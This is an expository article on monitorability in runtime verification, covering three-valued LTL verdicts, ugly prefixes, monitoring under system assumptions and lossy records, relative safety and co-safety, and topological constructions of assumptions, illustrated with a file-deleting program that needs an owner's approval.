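# Monitorability under system assumptions and unreliable observation

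## What a monitor can conclude from a finite record

Runtime verification checks a computer system as it runs. A separate program, the monitor, receives the system's events one at a time and checks them against a requirement written beforehand, for instance that the system never deletes a file without permission. Model checking, a related technique, examines every possible execution before the system runs, so it requires a precise description of the system. A monitor checks only the execution in progress and requires no such description, so it can be used on black boxes, as Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011) point out in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. In most applications it also needs little memory, but at any point it has seen only the beginning of the execution.

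Suppose a program deletes old files for its owner. At each step, one of four kinds of event happens: *ask* (the program requests permission), *approve* (the owner grants it), *delete* (the program removes a file) or *other* (anything else). A run is the infinite sequence of events that the system produces, and a prefix is any finite part of a run that begins at its start. Real programs halt, but one can model a halted program as emitting *other* forever.

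A requirement is a set of runs, namely those that count as correct. Two requirements will do for the file-clearing program:

- no *delete* before an *approve*;
- every *ask* is eventually followed by an *approve*.

The first is a crude permission rule, since a single *approve* allows every later *delete*. The second requires the owner to answer every request.

The usual notation for such requirements is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. LTL adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→).

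| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| X p | p holds at the next step |
| F p | p holds now or at some later step ("eventually") |
| G p | p holds now and at every later step ("always") |
| p U q | q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that ("until") |

A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the run's first step. The second requirement is then G(*ask* → F *approve*), and the first is (¬*delete* U *approve*) ∨ G ¬*delete*. The first includes G ¬*delete* because U requires *approve* to happen at some point. Without it, a run with no *delete* and no *approve* would count as incorrect, although a permission rule would normally allow such a run.

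### Three verdicts

Whether a run satisfies a formula depends on the whole infinite run, and the monitor has only a prefix u. Bauer and colleagues deal with this by looking at every way in which u could go on. Their verdict on u is

- *satisfied*, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies the requirement;
- *violated*, if no infinite continuation of u satisfies it;
- *undecided*, otherwise.

They argue that two values would mislead. After *other*, *other*, the permission rule has neither failed nor succeeded, and an engineer needs to distinguish that situation from one in which the danger has passed. Under the three-valued definition, a verdict of satisfied or violated comes at the earliest event that justifies it. The verdict is also final, because every continuation of a longer prefix is a continuation of the shorter one.

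The definition quantifies over infinitely many infinite sequences, but a small machine can compute the verdict. It is built from two Büchi automata, which are finite-state machines that read infinite sequences and accept those on which they can pass through certain marked states infinitely often. One automaton accepts the runs that satisfy the requirement, and the other accepts those that violate it. A state is live if the automaton can still accept some sequence from it. The monitor feeds the incoming events to both automata and tracks the states each could have reached. If the first automaton has no live state left among these, no continuation can satisfy the requirement and the verdict is violated. If the second has none left, the verdict is satisfied. As long as both have one, the verdict is undecided. In the worst case, the size of a monitor precomputed as a single deterministic machine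 is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but the monitors that Bauer and colleagues built for real specifications had about as many states as the formula had symbols.

For the permission rule, the resulting monitor has three states. It starts in undecided, moves to satisfied on an *approve* or to violated on a *delete*, and then stays there. If the second half of the formula is dropped, an *approve* must eventually come, but the monitor is the same. The two formulas differ only on runs in which neither event ever happens, and no finite prefix is enough to identify such a run.

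### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi had earlier named the two kinds of prefix that settle a requirement. Every continuation of a good prefix satisfies the requirement, and every continuation of a bad prefix violates it. Bauer and colleagues added the ugly prefix, which no finite extension can make either good or bad, so continuing to monitor after one is pointless. Many prefixes are none of these. For the permission rule, *other*, *other* is an example, since the next event could settle the requirement.

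A requirement is monitorable if it has no ugly prefix, meaning that every finite prefix can be continued to one that settles the requirement. The permission rule is monitorable because, while it is undecided, an *approve* would satisfy it and a *delete* would violate it.

The rule about answering requests is not monitorable. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) proves this for requests and acknowledgements in general. Any finite prefix u can be continued in two ways. If *approve* repeats forever, every *ask* in u is followed by an *approve* and no new *ask* appears, so the run is correct. If *ask* repeats forever, the new requests are never answered, so the run is incorrect. No prefix is therefore good or bad, which makes every prefix ugly, including the empty one, and the monitor has a single state whose output is always undecided. The proof relies entirely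 on the assumption that the system can continue in either way after any prefix.

Requirements of this sort are common. Bauer and colleagues ran their construction on a catalogue of specifications that Matthew Dwyer and others had collected from practice. For 43 of its 97 usable LTL formulas, the construction produced a monitor with only that one useless state. The other 54 were monitorable.

Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks, who proposed the definition in 2006, defined monitorability for a requirement *after a given prefix*. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) shows that later writers turned this into a property of the requirement alone in two ways, by demanding it after every prefix (the strong sense) or after at least one (the weak sense). The two rules of the file-clearing program, combined into a single requirement, show the difference. If the first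 event is a *delete*, the combined requirement is permanently violated, so at least one prefix settles it. If the first event is an *approve*, the permission rule is permanently satisfied and only the rule about requests remains, so the prefix is ugly. The combined requirement is therefore monitorable only in the weak sense. Aceto and colleagues suspect that Pnueli and Zaks meant the weak sense, but the strong sense, which allows no ugly prefixes, is the standard.

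### A verdict that can come and a verdict that will

Monitorable requirements are easier to understand in relation to three older classes. A requirement is a safety requirement if every violation can be detected from a finite prefix, and a co-safety requirement if every satisfaction can. A liveness requirement is one that no finite prefix can rule out.

| Requirement | Safety | Co-safety | Liveness | Monitorable |
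|---|---|---|---|---|
| no *delete* before an *approve* | yes | no | no | yes |
| an *approve* eventually happens | no | yes | yes | yes |
| the second event is an *approve* | yes | yes | no | yes |
| every *ask* is eventually followed by an *approve* | no | no | yes | no |

All safety and co-safety requirements are monitorable, and so are their finite combinations by "and", "or" and "not". Amjad and colleagues have checked the result for combinations in the proof assistant Isabelle, along with the rest of their hierarchy of definitions. A liveness requirement can also be monitorable. For example, a single *approve* permanently satisfies the one in the second row.

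If a requirement is monitorable, a verdict always remains possible, whatever has happened so far, but it may never arrive. For example, if the file-clearing program only ever emits *ask* and *other*, the permission rule stays undecided however many events occur. For a safety requirement, a run that stays undecided forever is correct, although nobody can watch for that long.

Even this reasoning fails for monitorable requirements in general. An example from Bauer and colleagues, adapted to the file-clearing program, requires that either an *approve* comes with no *delete* before it or the run consists only of *ask*. An *approve* or a *delete* always settles this requirement, so it is monitorable. Yet the run *ask*, *ask*, *ask*, … satisfies it, the run *other*, *other*, *other*, … violates it, and the monitor's output stays undecided for ever on both. Amjad and colleagues show that a requirement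 must be both safety and co-safety to guarantee a verdict on every run. "The second event is an *approve*" is both, but few requirements of practical interest are.

One option is to let verdicts change. Bauer and colleagues also proposed a four-valued scheme that replaces "undecided" with "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated", depending on whether the run would satisfy the property if it stopped now. For the rule about requests, the verdict would be "presumably violated" while an *ask* is waiting and "presumably satisfied" once the *approve* arrives, and it would keep switching as new requests arrive and are approved. This is useful on a dashboard, but no presumptive verdict supports any conclusion about the run as a whole. The alternative is to keep verdicts final and re-examine the definition's assumptions.

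### Two premises

*A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, 2015) describes an oddity that points to the first premise. If we add a fifth event, *meltdown*, to the file-clearing program's list and count every run that contains it as incorrect, the rule about requests becomes monitorable, because a *meltdown* after any prefix would settle it. But *meltdown* never occurs. The resulting monitor only watches for a *meltdown*, so it never reports anything, and nobody learns anything about unanswered requests.

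The oddity comes from the phrase "every infinite continuation". The classical definition counts any sequence of events as a possible future, including ones that the system could never produce. That is the right choice when nobody knows anything about the system. But Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019) object that we almost always know something about it, for example from its designers' models. They introduce an approach that they call assumption-based runtime verification.

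The second premise is that the monitor sees every event, correctly and in order. The definition assumes this implicitly by using u for both the prefix that the system produced and the sequence that the monitor received. Logging that samples events, a network that drops messages or a sensor that misreads will each break this premise. It is better to use two terms, "run" for what happened and "record" for the finite sequence that reached the monitor.

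### The runs that fit the record

Both premises can be relaxed within one scheme, which needs three ingredients besides the requirement P:

- a record r;
- an assumption A, the set of runs to which the system is taken to be confined;
- a relation R between prefixes and records, where u R r means that the monitor may have received r when the system had produced u.

Now collect the allowed runs that fit the record:

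C(r) = { w in A : some finite prefix u of w has u R r }

When C(r) is not empty, the verdict is satisfied if all its members satisfy P, violated if none do, and undecided if only some do. If C(r) is empty, no allowed run could have led to this record, so either the assumption or the account of the recording is wrong. The classical theory is the special case in which A contains every sequence of events and u R r holds only when u and r are identical. C(r) is then the set of all continuations of r.

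A verdict can be trusted if the system stays within A and R covers whatever happened to the events on their way to the monitor. The actual run is then a member of C(r), so anything true of every member is true of it. If either assumption is false, the actual run may be missing from C(r), and a property shared by every member may not hold for the actual run.

Knowledge about the system makes A smaller, and C(r) shrinks with it. Suppose that the owner's approval service shuts down for good at the first *delete*, so that no *approve* ever follows a *delete*. Then every allowed run that fits the record *ask*, *delete* violates the rule about requests, because that *ask* will never get its *approve*. A verdict also remains possible after every other prefix that the assumption allows, since an *ask* followed by a *delete* would always produce one. The requirement, which had only ugly prefixes without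 the assumption, is now monitorable in the sense that *Monitorability under assumptions* (Henzinger and Sarac, 2020) made precise.

Unreliable recording has the opposite effect because it lets more runs fit the same record. If the system can again do anything, but the connection to the monitor may silently lose at most one event in the whole run, then every record r fits both a run that satisfies the permission rule and one that breaks it. The lost event could have been an *approve* at the very start, in which case the rule holds, or a *delete* at the very start, in which case the rule was broken at once. No record can therefore justify a verdict, even though the requirement has a three-state monitor when no events can be lost.

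The two changes can also partly cancel out. Kallwies, Leucker and colleagues study monitors subject to both in *Anticipatory Recurrent Monitoring with Uncertainty and Assumptions*. If the connection may still lose one event, but an *approve* only ever comes directly after an *ask*, then a record that begins with *delete* now proves a violation. For the program to have had permission, both an *ask* and an *approve* would have to be missing, and only one event can be lost. A record that begins with *approve* proves that the rule holds, because the missing event must be the *ask* just before it. The record *ask*, *approve* appears to follow the rule but proves nothing, because a *delete* may have been lost before it. The verdict stays undecided until a later gap, such as an *approve* with no *ask* before it, shows that the one loss happened elsewhere.

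## Checking a requirement when only some runs are possible

To isolate the effect of an assumption, we again let the monitor receive every event correctly and in order, so the record is the prefix. Henzinger and Sarac name three sources of assumptions: knowledge of the system, knowledge of its environment (for instance, that time never stops), and the results of another monitor. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, classifies systems by how much is known about them. A white-box system has a model that accurately reflects the implementation, a gray-box system has a model that omits or hides some details, and a black-box system has no reliable model. The classical definition of monitorability treats every system as a black box.

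### Settling a requirement under an assumption

Call a finite prefix allowed if at least one run in the assumption A begins with it. The definitions of Henzinger and Sarac then follow the classical ones, with "every continuation" narrowed to the continuations in A:

- An allowed prefix *positively determines* P under A if every run in A that begins with it satisfies P.
- An allowed prefix *negatively determines* P under A if every run in A that begins with it violates P.
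- P is *monitorable under A* if every allowed prefix has a finite extension that is still allowed and that determines P under A, positively or negatively.

Because the extension must still be allowed, a *meltdown* that never occurs no longer makes a requirement monitorable.

Their leading example concerns requests and acknowledgements. For the file-clearing program, P is again the rule that every *ask* is eventually followed by an *approve*. The assumption is that if the program asks twice with no *approve* in between, no *approve* will ever come again. One can picture an owner who blocks the program's messages for good once it starts to nag. In LTL this is

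G(*ask* → X(¬*ask* W (*approve* ∨ G ¬*approve*)))

where p W q, the weak form of "until", abbreviates (p U q) ∨ G p.

After any allowed prefix, the program may continue with *ask*, *ask*. No *approve* can follow, so the last request stays unanswered and the run violates P. Every allowed prefix therefore has an allowed extension that settles whether P holds, so P is monitorable under this two-asks assumption.

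The monitor can now detect some violations, but it will miss others. If the program asks once and then emits only *other*, the owner never answers and the run violates P. But an *approve* remains possible after every prefix of that run, so the verdict stays undecided forever. The monitor can also never output "satisfied", because the program could still ask twice in a row no matter how many requests the owner has answered.

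A stronger assumption lets the monitor detect the violation that it misses under the two-asks assumption. Suppose the owner either answers an *ask* with the next event or never approves anything again. Under this now-or-never assumption, a single *ask* followed by any event other than *approve* proves a violation.

| Run | No assumption | Two-asks | Now-or-never |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ask*, *approve*, *ask*, *approve*, … | undecided for ever | undecided for ever | undecided for ever |
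| *ask*, *other*, *other*, … | undecided for ever | undecided for ever | violated at the second event |
| *ask*, *ask*, *ask*, … | undecided for ever | violated at the second event | violated at the second event |

Assumptions can make satisfaction detectable too. In an example from Bollig, a system does routine work for some finite time, produces exactly one of two events, *e* (an error) or *r*, and then does routine work for ever. The requirement is that no error ever occurs. Without assumptions about the system, no finite prefix can confirm this, because an error could always come later. Here an *r* confirms it, because no *e* can follow. Every run contains either *r* or *e*, so the monitor always reaches a verdict eventually.

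### Why "P and A" is a different requirement

Henzinger and Sarac show that monitoring P under the assumption A is a different problem from building an ordinary monitor for "P and A". P can be monitorable under A when "P and A" is not monitorable classically, and the reverse can also happen. Simplified versions of their two counterexamples apply to the file-clearing program.

Let A be the assumption that *other* happens infinitely often, and let P be the permission rule that no *delete* happens before an *approve*. Under A, the first *approve* or *delete* settles P, just as it does without A. Suppose instead that the requirement is "P and A", with no assumption. Once an *approve* has occurred with no earlier *delete*, the run is correct if it continues with *other* forever and incorrect if it continues with *ask* forever. No later prefix can settle the requirement, because the monitor now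 has to check A as well, and no finite prefix can show whether something happens infinitely often.

For the other direction, let A be the assumption that the program never deletes anything, and let P require that from some point on every event is *other*. The conjunction is monitorable, since a *delete* after any prefix would violate it. But P is not monitorable under A, because every allowed prefix can continue with *other* for ever, which satisfies P, or with *ask* for ever, which violates it. The classical monitor for the conjunction could only report that the assumption had failed.

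Two formulas connect the two approaches exactly. An allowed prefix negatively determines P under A when it is a bad prefix of "P and A", because then no run that begins with it is both in A and correct. It positively determines P under A when it is a good prefix of "if A, then P". A monitor that checks only one of these formulas can give at most one of the two final verdicts correctly.

### Combining requirements

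If requirements are monitorable under a fixed assumption, so are their negations, conjunctions and disjunctions, as in the classical setting. Henzinger and Sarac give a short proof.

Negation only swaps the two final verdicts. For "P and Q", take any allowed prefix. Because P is monitorable under A, some allowed extension settles P. That extension is also an allowed prefix, and Q is monitorable under A, so a further allowed extension settles Q. The longer prefix still settles P, because verdicts are final. If P and Q are both satisfied, "P and Q" is satisfied, and if either is violated, "P and Q" is violated. "P or Q" is the negation of "not P and not Q", so it follows from the cases above.

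The proof needs monitorability in the strong sense, after every allowed prefix, because we cannot choose the prefix at which P settles. It fails with the weak sense. Suppose one requirement is that either the first event is an *ask* or *other* happens infinitely often, and a second is the same with *approve* in place of *ask*. A first event of *ask* settles the first requirement, and a first event of *approve* settles the second. But no first event is both, so their conjunction is equivalent to *other* happening infinitely often, which no prefix settles.

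### Weakening, strengthening and intersecting assumptions

Assumptions do not combine so well. Weakening an assumption can make a monitorable property unmonitorable. Let P require that the program deletes at least one file and that every *ask* is eventually followed by an *approve*. If we assume that the owner eventually answers every *ask* with an *approve*, the first *delete* settles P as satisfied. Without that assumption, no prefix settles P, because no monitor can check the condition on *ask* and *approve*.

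More surprisingly, a *stronger* assumption can make a monitorable requirement unmonitorable. Henzinger and Sarac prove this with an abstract example, and the rule about requests provides another. The rule is monitorable under the two-asks assumption. Suppose we also learn that the program never asks again while a request is waiting, which rules out the prefix *ask*, *ask*. After any remaining prefix, the owner may answer everything from then on or may leave a request waiting forever. No finite observation can distinguish these cases, so the rule is no longer monitorable.

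Yet on every run that can actually happen, a monitor that uses the stronger assumption reaches any verdict at least as early as one that uses the weaker assumption. If a prefix settles P under the weaker assumption and the stronger one still allows it, it settles P under the stronger one too, because there are fewer runs left to check. Strengthening the assumption removed only prefixes that a polite program never produces. The requirement had counted as monitorable because those prefixes could reveal a violation, and no others could.

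Intersecting two assumptions strengthens both, so it can also make a monitorable requirement unmonitorable. Let P require that *ask* and *delete* never occur and that, from some point on, every event is *other*. P is monitorable if we assume only that the program never asks, because a *delete* would still show that P is violated, and an *ask* would do the same if we assume only that the program never deletes. Under both assumptions, only *approve* and *other* remain. Any prefix made of these two events can go on to satisfy or violate P, so a monitor can never reach a verdict.

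### Uniting assumptions

Taking the union of two assumptions means assuming that at least one of them holds, without knowing which. Henzinger and Sarac consider this the most interesting case because in practice one wants to assume as little as possible, and taking a union is one way to weaken an assumption.

Let P require that *approve* happens infinitely often, and suppose the program has two versions. After a *delete*, approvals continue forever in version A, but only finitely many occur in version B. If we know which version is running, a *delete* is enough to tell us whether P holds, since P is satisfied in A and violated in B. If we don't know the version, a *delete* doesn't determine whether P holds, because any finite number of later approvals is possible in B and any finite stretch without approvals is possible in A. Every run is possible in at least one version, so the union of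 the two assumptions rules out no runs.

The problem arises because the two versions give opposite verdicts on the same prefix. Henzinger and Sarac call A and B *compatible* with respect to P if, whenever a prefix settles P one way under A, B allows no extension of it (including the prefix itself) that settles P the other way under B, and the same holds with A and B exchanged. If P is monitorable under each of two compatible assumptions, it is monitorable under their union.

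The proof starts with a prefix that A allows and extends it to a prefix v that settles P under A, say as satisfied. If B does not allow v, every run in the union that begins with v lies in A and therefore satisfies P. If B allows v, v can be extended to a prefix w that settles P under B. By compatibility, the verdict at w must also be "satisfied". Every run in the union that begins with w lies in A or in B, and in both cases it satisfies P.

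Compatibility is sufficient but not necessary. If version B allowed no *approve* after a *delete*, they would still be incompatible, because a *delete* would settle P in opposite ways in the two versions. But a single *approve* after the *delete* would rule out B, and P would then be certain to hold, so P is monitorable under this union. Conflicting verdicts therefore don't prevent monitoring if some possible event would distinguish the two assumptions.

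### When monitorability carries over

Henzinger and Sarac also give conditions for moving between a stronger assumption B and a weaker assumption A that contains it. In both directions, they suppose that every run in A that satisfies P is also in B, so the two assumptions differ only in runs that violate P.

If P is monitorable under B, it is also monitorable under the weaker assumption A if B, treated as a requirement, is itself monitorable under A. Any prefix the monitor has seen can then be extended until it is certain whether the run is in B. If the run is in B, a further extension determines whether it satisfies P, because P is monitorable under B. If the run is outside B, it violates P. The condition fails in the example with the deleted file because B was the rule that every *ask* gets its *approve*, and that rule is not monitorable.

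Going from A to the stronger assumption B again requires B to be monitorable under A. It also requires P to fail early enough that any prefix proving the run is outside B has a strictly shorter prefix that already proves a violation of P. The polite program shows why this second condition is needed. A second *ask* in a row would prove that the run violates P, but it would also prove that the program is not polite, so the verdict on P would come one event too late to be reached under the stronger assumption.

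These conditions are useful for checking a particular change, but awkward to apply each time someone learns something new about a system. It would be better to have a class of requirements for which additional knowledge never does harm.

### Safety and co-safety relative to an assumption

Such a class goes back to Henzinger (1992), who wanted to explain in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* why deadlines do not fit the usual division into safety and liveness. A requirement that an *approve* eventually comes is a liveness requirement. If the *approve* must come within a fixed time, the requirement looks much more like safety, but only because time keeps advancing.

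Suppose the events include the *tick* of a clock, and after each *ask*, an *approve* must come before the fifth *tick*. The run *ask*, *other*, *other*, … violates this requirement because the *approve* never comes. But the clock never ticks, so the deadline never passes and no finite prefix reveals the violation. Strictly, then, the requirement is not a safety requirement. If we assume infinitely many ticks, the fifth *tick* must arrive, so every violation shows in some finite prefix.

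Henzinger therefore defined safety relative to a condition such as the progress of time, and Henzinger and Sarac extend the idea to co-safety:

- P is a safety requirement under A if every run in A that violates P has a finite prefix that negatively determines P under A.
- P is a co-safety requirement under A if every run in A that satisfies P has a finite prefix that positively determines P under A.

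The rule about requests is a safety requirement under the now-or-never assumption, because every violation shows at the event after the neglected *ask*. It is not a safety requirement under the two-asks assumption, because the violation never shows in the run with a single neglected *ask*. An example of relative co-safety is the requirement that an *approve* eventually happens and the program asks only finitely often. This requirement is not monitorable without an assumption. If a built-in retry limit guarantees that the program eventually stops asking, the first *approve* is enough to conclude that the requirement is satisfied.

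Every requirement P that is safe relative to A is monitorable under A. If some allowed continuation of an allowed prefix violates P, then by definition a finite part of that run proves the violation, and the prefix can be extended along that run to include that part. If no allowed continuation violates P, the prefix already settles P as satisfied. The same argument with the verdicts swapped shows that relatively co-safe requirements are monitorable. Because "not", "and" and "or" preserve monitorability under a fixed assumption, all Boolean combinations of relatively safe and relatively co-safe requirements are also monitorable.

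A relatively safe requirement also stays relatively safe when the assumption is strengthened. If B is stronger than A, every run in B that violates P is also a run in A that violates P, so it has a prefix that proves the violation under A. That prefix also proves it under B, because B allows no continuations that A rules out. The same argument works for co-safety, and the result extends to Boolean combinations of relatively safe and relatively co-safe requirements. So under the now-or-never assumption, an *ask* followed by *other* still proves a violation after we learn that the program is polite. Under the two-asks assumption, the same knowledge removed every possible verdict, so the rule about requests is not such a combination there, even though it is monitorable.

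If the aim is to catch violations, relative safety is thus a better target than monitorability when choosing an assumption, because it ensures that the monitor catches every violation and monitorability does not. As in the classical case, a requirement that is both safe and co-safe relative to A guarantees a verdict on every run in A. Bollig's example with *r* and *e* has this property.

Henzinger and Sarac note that their results on combining and changing assumptions, and on relative safety and co-safety, still hold when requirements and assumptions are limited to those LTL can express. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) extends the approach to requirements with exact times. Its general definition allows arbitrary sets of timed runs, so it does not give an algorithm. To get one, the paper represents requirements and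 assumptions as timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks.

### Knowledge that arrives during the run

An assumption fixes in advance which runs are possible. *A Framework for Parameterized Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2018) instead gives the monitor more information. The software that feeds the monitor may report both events and conditions that hold in the system's current state, such as that a certain action is impossible there.

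Such reports matter because the requirements concern what a system *can* do, which a single run does not fully reveal. The requirements are written in a version of the modal µ-calculus, a logic in which [a]φ means that φ holds after every possible a, and ⟨a⟩φ means that a is possible and can lead to a state where φ holds. Seeing an a proves that a was possible, but not seeing one doesn't prove that it was impossible, because the system may have done something else.

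One of their examples is a server that receives a request, may respond positively, and then has to allocate a resource. If allocation is impossible after a request, the server must not give a positive response:

[*request*](⟨*allocate*⟩true ∨ [*respond*]false)

A monitor cannot establish from events alone that this rule has been broken. It may see a request and a response, but not that allocation was impossible in between. If the software reports that allocation is impossible, a response right after that report proves the violation.

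Aceto and colleagues call such a monitor correct for φ if it can reject every system that violates φ and no others. A monitor can reject a system if at least one run of the system leads to a rejection. For monitors that see only events, the requirements that have correct monitors are those one can write with "true", "false", [a], "and", and a form of recursion that expresses "always". For monitors that also receive conditions from a set C, one may add "if c, then φ" for every c in C. Aceto and colleagues prove that any other requirement with a correct monitor is equivalent to one in this fragment of the logic.

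Besides reports that an action is impossible, Aceto and colleagues consider conditions that come from logs of earlier runs or from annotations produced by analyzing the program's code a limited number of steps ahead. Suppose a requirement states that in its starting state the program is unable to *ask* or unable to *delete*. A single run can begin with only one of these events, so it cannot refute the requirement. But if the log of an earlier run from the same state begins with *ask*, a new run that begins with *delete* refutes it. Having one earlier run allows a requirement to contain a limited kind of "or", and having an unlimited number of them removes the limit.

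By this standard, the two-asks assumption would be too weak for the rule about requests. A program that asks once and then emits only *other* violates the rule, but no run of it gives the monitor a reason to reject. The standard is therefore closer to relative safety than to monitorability. Both approaches also depend on the added information being true. In the formal framework, a monitor can observe a condition only in a state where the condition holds, just as an assumption contains every run. Whether real instrumentation can supply such reports is an empirical question, and Aceto and colleagues left the experiments for later.

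### Verdicts with more than two values

Some requirements have answers other than yes or no, such as the longest delay in a run or the name of the process that holds a lock. For these, Gorostiaga and Sánchez (2022), in *Monitorability of Expressive Verdicts*, ask which answers a finite prefix can dismiss. A prefix dismisses an answer when no continuation of the prefix would produce it. If the only answers are "true" and "false", dismissing "true" means reporting a violation and dismissing "false" means reporting satisfaction. As before, an assumption limits the continuations to those in A. Gorostiaga and Sánchez call monitoring under such an assumption gray-box monitoring.

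They show that even a yes-or-no requirement can change class depending on the assumption. One example is the requirement that either p always holds or q holds at some point. Without an assumption, no finite prefix can refute it, since q might still come true. Under the assumption that p or q holds at every step, the requirement is trivially true, because any step without p has q. Under the assumption that q stays false once it is false, it becomes a safety requirement. It holds if q is true at the first step, and otherwise q will never be true, so the first step without p proves a violation.

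Their larger example is a monitor that joins a program already in progress and has to work out which process held which lock when monitoring began. Each possible answer is a list of locks paired with their holders. Without assumptions, the monitor may never determine the initial state of a lock that no process touches again. If every process eventually frees each lock it takes, then every lock held at the start will be freed. The release event names the process that held the lock, so the monitor can dismiss any list that lacks this pair. If every free lock is also eventually taken, the monitor will see each initially free lock being taken and can dismiss any list that gave it a holder. With both assumptions, the monitor can eventually dismiss every wrong list. The first assumption is a liveness requirement that no monitor could check, but assuming it helps the monitor rule out wrong lists.

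In *General Monitorability of Totally Ordered Verdict Domains* (2024), Gorostiaga and Sánchez examine numerical answers more closely. They use a quantitative LTL in which each proposition has a value between 0 and 1 at every step, and the value of "eventually p" is the least upper bound of the values that p takes. Under the assumption that this bound is strictly below 1, the monitor can rule out the answer 1 before it observes anything. However long it watches, it can never rule out an answer between the true one and 1, because p might still rise to that value at the next step.

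They sort requirements into nine classes, according to whether a monitor can rule out all, some or none of the answers above the true one, and whether it can do so on every run or only on some. Five of these classes are empty for yes-or-no requirements, but quantitative LTL has examples in all nine under suitable assumptions. Gorostiaga and Sánchez leave open how an assumption changes the class of a given requirement, except in one extreme case. If the assumption is the requirement itself, the requirement is trivially true and the monitor can report "satisfied" before the first event.

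## How much must be assumed to make a requirement checkable

The two-asks and now-or-never assumptions came from stories about how an owner might behave. Henzinger and Sarac also look for a systematic way to compute, from the requirement alone, an assumption that makes it monitorable. They use topology, the branch of mathematics that studies concepts such as closeness and boundary. For sets of runs, these concepts can be expressed in terms of good and bad prefixes.

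### Closure, interior and boundary

Let P be a requirement, with no assumption about the system.

- The *closure* of P is the set of runs that have no bad prefix.
- The *interior* of P is the set of runs that have a good prefix.
- The *boundary* of P is the set of runs that have neither, which are the runs on which the verdict stays undecided for ever.

The boundary contains two kinds of run. An *undetectable violation* is a run that violates P but has no bad prefix, and an *undetectable satisfaction* is a run that satisfies P but has no good prefix. A safety requirement has no undetectable violations, so it equals its closure. A co-safety requirement has no undetectable satisfactions, so it equals its interior. The closure of a liveness requirement contains every run.

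The permission rule is monitorable, although its boundary contains every run with no *approve* and no *delete*. A verdict remains possible throughout such a run. A verdict becomes impossible only after an ugly prefix, which is one whose continuations all lie in the boundary. The runs with an ugly prefix form the interior of the boundary. *Topology, monitorable properties and runtime verification* (Diekert and Leucker, 2014) therefore characterizes a requirement as monitorable exactly when its boundary has an empty interior. The rule that every *ask* is eventually followed by an *approve* is not monitorable, because its boundary, and therefore the interior, contains every run.

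### Three constructed assumptions

If the boundary is the obstacle, an obvious remedy is to assume that the system never produces certain runs in it. Henzinger and Sarac construct three assumptions in this way:

- *No undetectable violations* removes the runs that violate P without a bad prefix. Every remaining violation has one, so P is a safety requirement under this assumption.
- *No undetectable satisfactions* removes the runs that satisfy P without a good prefix, which makes P a co-safety requirement under the assumption.
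- *Clear ahead* removes the closure of the boundary's interior, meaning every run that could still turn into one with an ugly prefix at any point. Each remaining run reaches a point after which no ugly prefix is possible, and from there a verdict can always come.

If P is already safe, co-safe or monitorable, the corresponding construction removes nothing. If LTL can express P, it can also express all three assumptions.

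One of their examples, adapted to the file-clearing program, combines two conditions. The second event must be an *ask*, and either the first event is an *approve* or *approve* happens infinitely often. A second event other than *ask* is enough to violate this requirement, and the prefix *approve*, *ask* is enough to satisfy it. If a run begins with some event other than *approve*, followed by an *ask*, its correctness depends on whether *approve* happens infinitely often, which no finite prefix can show. The closure is thus the set of runs whose second event is an *ask*, the interior is the set of runs that begin with *approve*, *ask*, and the boundary is the set of runs that begin with any other event followed by an *ask*. Because the first two events determine whether a run is in the boundary, the boundary is its own interior, and taking the closure adds no runs.

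| Run | No assumption | No undetectable violations | No undetectable satisfactions | Clear ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *approve*, then *ask* | satisfied at event 2 | satisfied at event 2 | satisfied at event 2 | satisfied at event 2 |
| *approve*, then not *ask* | violated at event 2 | violated at event 2 | violated at event 2 | violated at event 2 |
| not *approve*, then not *ask* | violated at event 2 | violated at event 2 | violated at event 1 | violated at event 1 |
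| not *approve*, then *ask*; infinitely many *approve* | undecided for ever | satisfied at event 2 | ruled out | ruled out |
| not *approve*, then *ask*; finitely many *approve* | undecided for ever | ruled out | violated at event 1 | ruled out |

Every run that an assumption allows now gets a verdict by the second event, but the verdict for the same events depends on which assumption we choose. The prefix *other*, *ask* proves satisfaction under one assumption and violation under another, and it cannot occur under "clear ahead".

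Henzinger and Sarac prove that "no undetectable violations" is maximal, meaning that P stops being a safety requirement if we add even one run to the assumption. The added run must be an undetectable violation. Each of its prefixes can also continue to a correct run, which the assumption allows, so no prefix could prove the violation. The same argument with the verdicts exchanged shows that "no undetectable satisfactions" is maximal for co-safety. These results leave open whether P remains monitorable under a larger assumption and whether a quite different assumption would serve as well.

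"Clear ahead" can remove more runs than necessary. Suppose the requirement combines the permission rule and the rule about requests. After an *approve* with no earlier *delete*, every prefix is ugly. A run of only *ask* and *other* never has an ugly prefix, but "clear ahead" removes it too, because an *approve* could produce one. The only runs left are those in which a *delete* comes before any *approve*. They all violate the requirement, so the monitor can report a violation before the first event. Removing only the runs that have an ugly prefix would have been enough. Any prefix of a remaining run can then be extended to a good or bad one, and every continuation of a good or bad prefix remains allowed. The monitor would then report a violation at the first *ask* or *delete*. An *ask* is enough because no remaining run has an *approve* before a *delete*, so either a *delete* comes without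 permission or the request is never answered.

### Requirements on which no prefix gives information

The constructions break down on the requirement that *approve* happens infinitely often. Any finite prefix can continue so as to satisfy it or to violate it, which means that its closure contains every run and its interior contains none. All correct runs are undetectable satisfactions and all incorrect runs are undetectable violations. Henzinger and Sarac work out what follows:

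- "No undetectable violations" becomes the requirement itself.
- "No undetectable satisfactions" becomes its negation.
- "Clear ahead" allows no runs at all.

The first two assumptions make the requirement monitorable, but only because the monitor can announce the assumed answer before anything has happened. Doron Peled and Klaus Havelund describe such requirements as having zero monitoring information. Such requirements are also far from monitorable in another sense. Diekert and colleagues note that "infinitely many *a*" cannot be built by joining monitorable requirements with "or", even countably many of them.

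The rule about requests has the same closure and interior, so the constructions give the same three useless results. Yet the two-asks assumption makes the rule monitorable while allowing both correct and incorrect runs. So the constructions do not measure the least knowledge a useful monitor needs.

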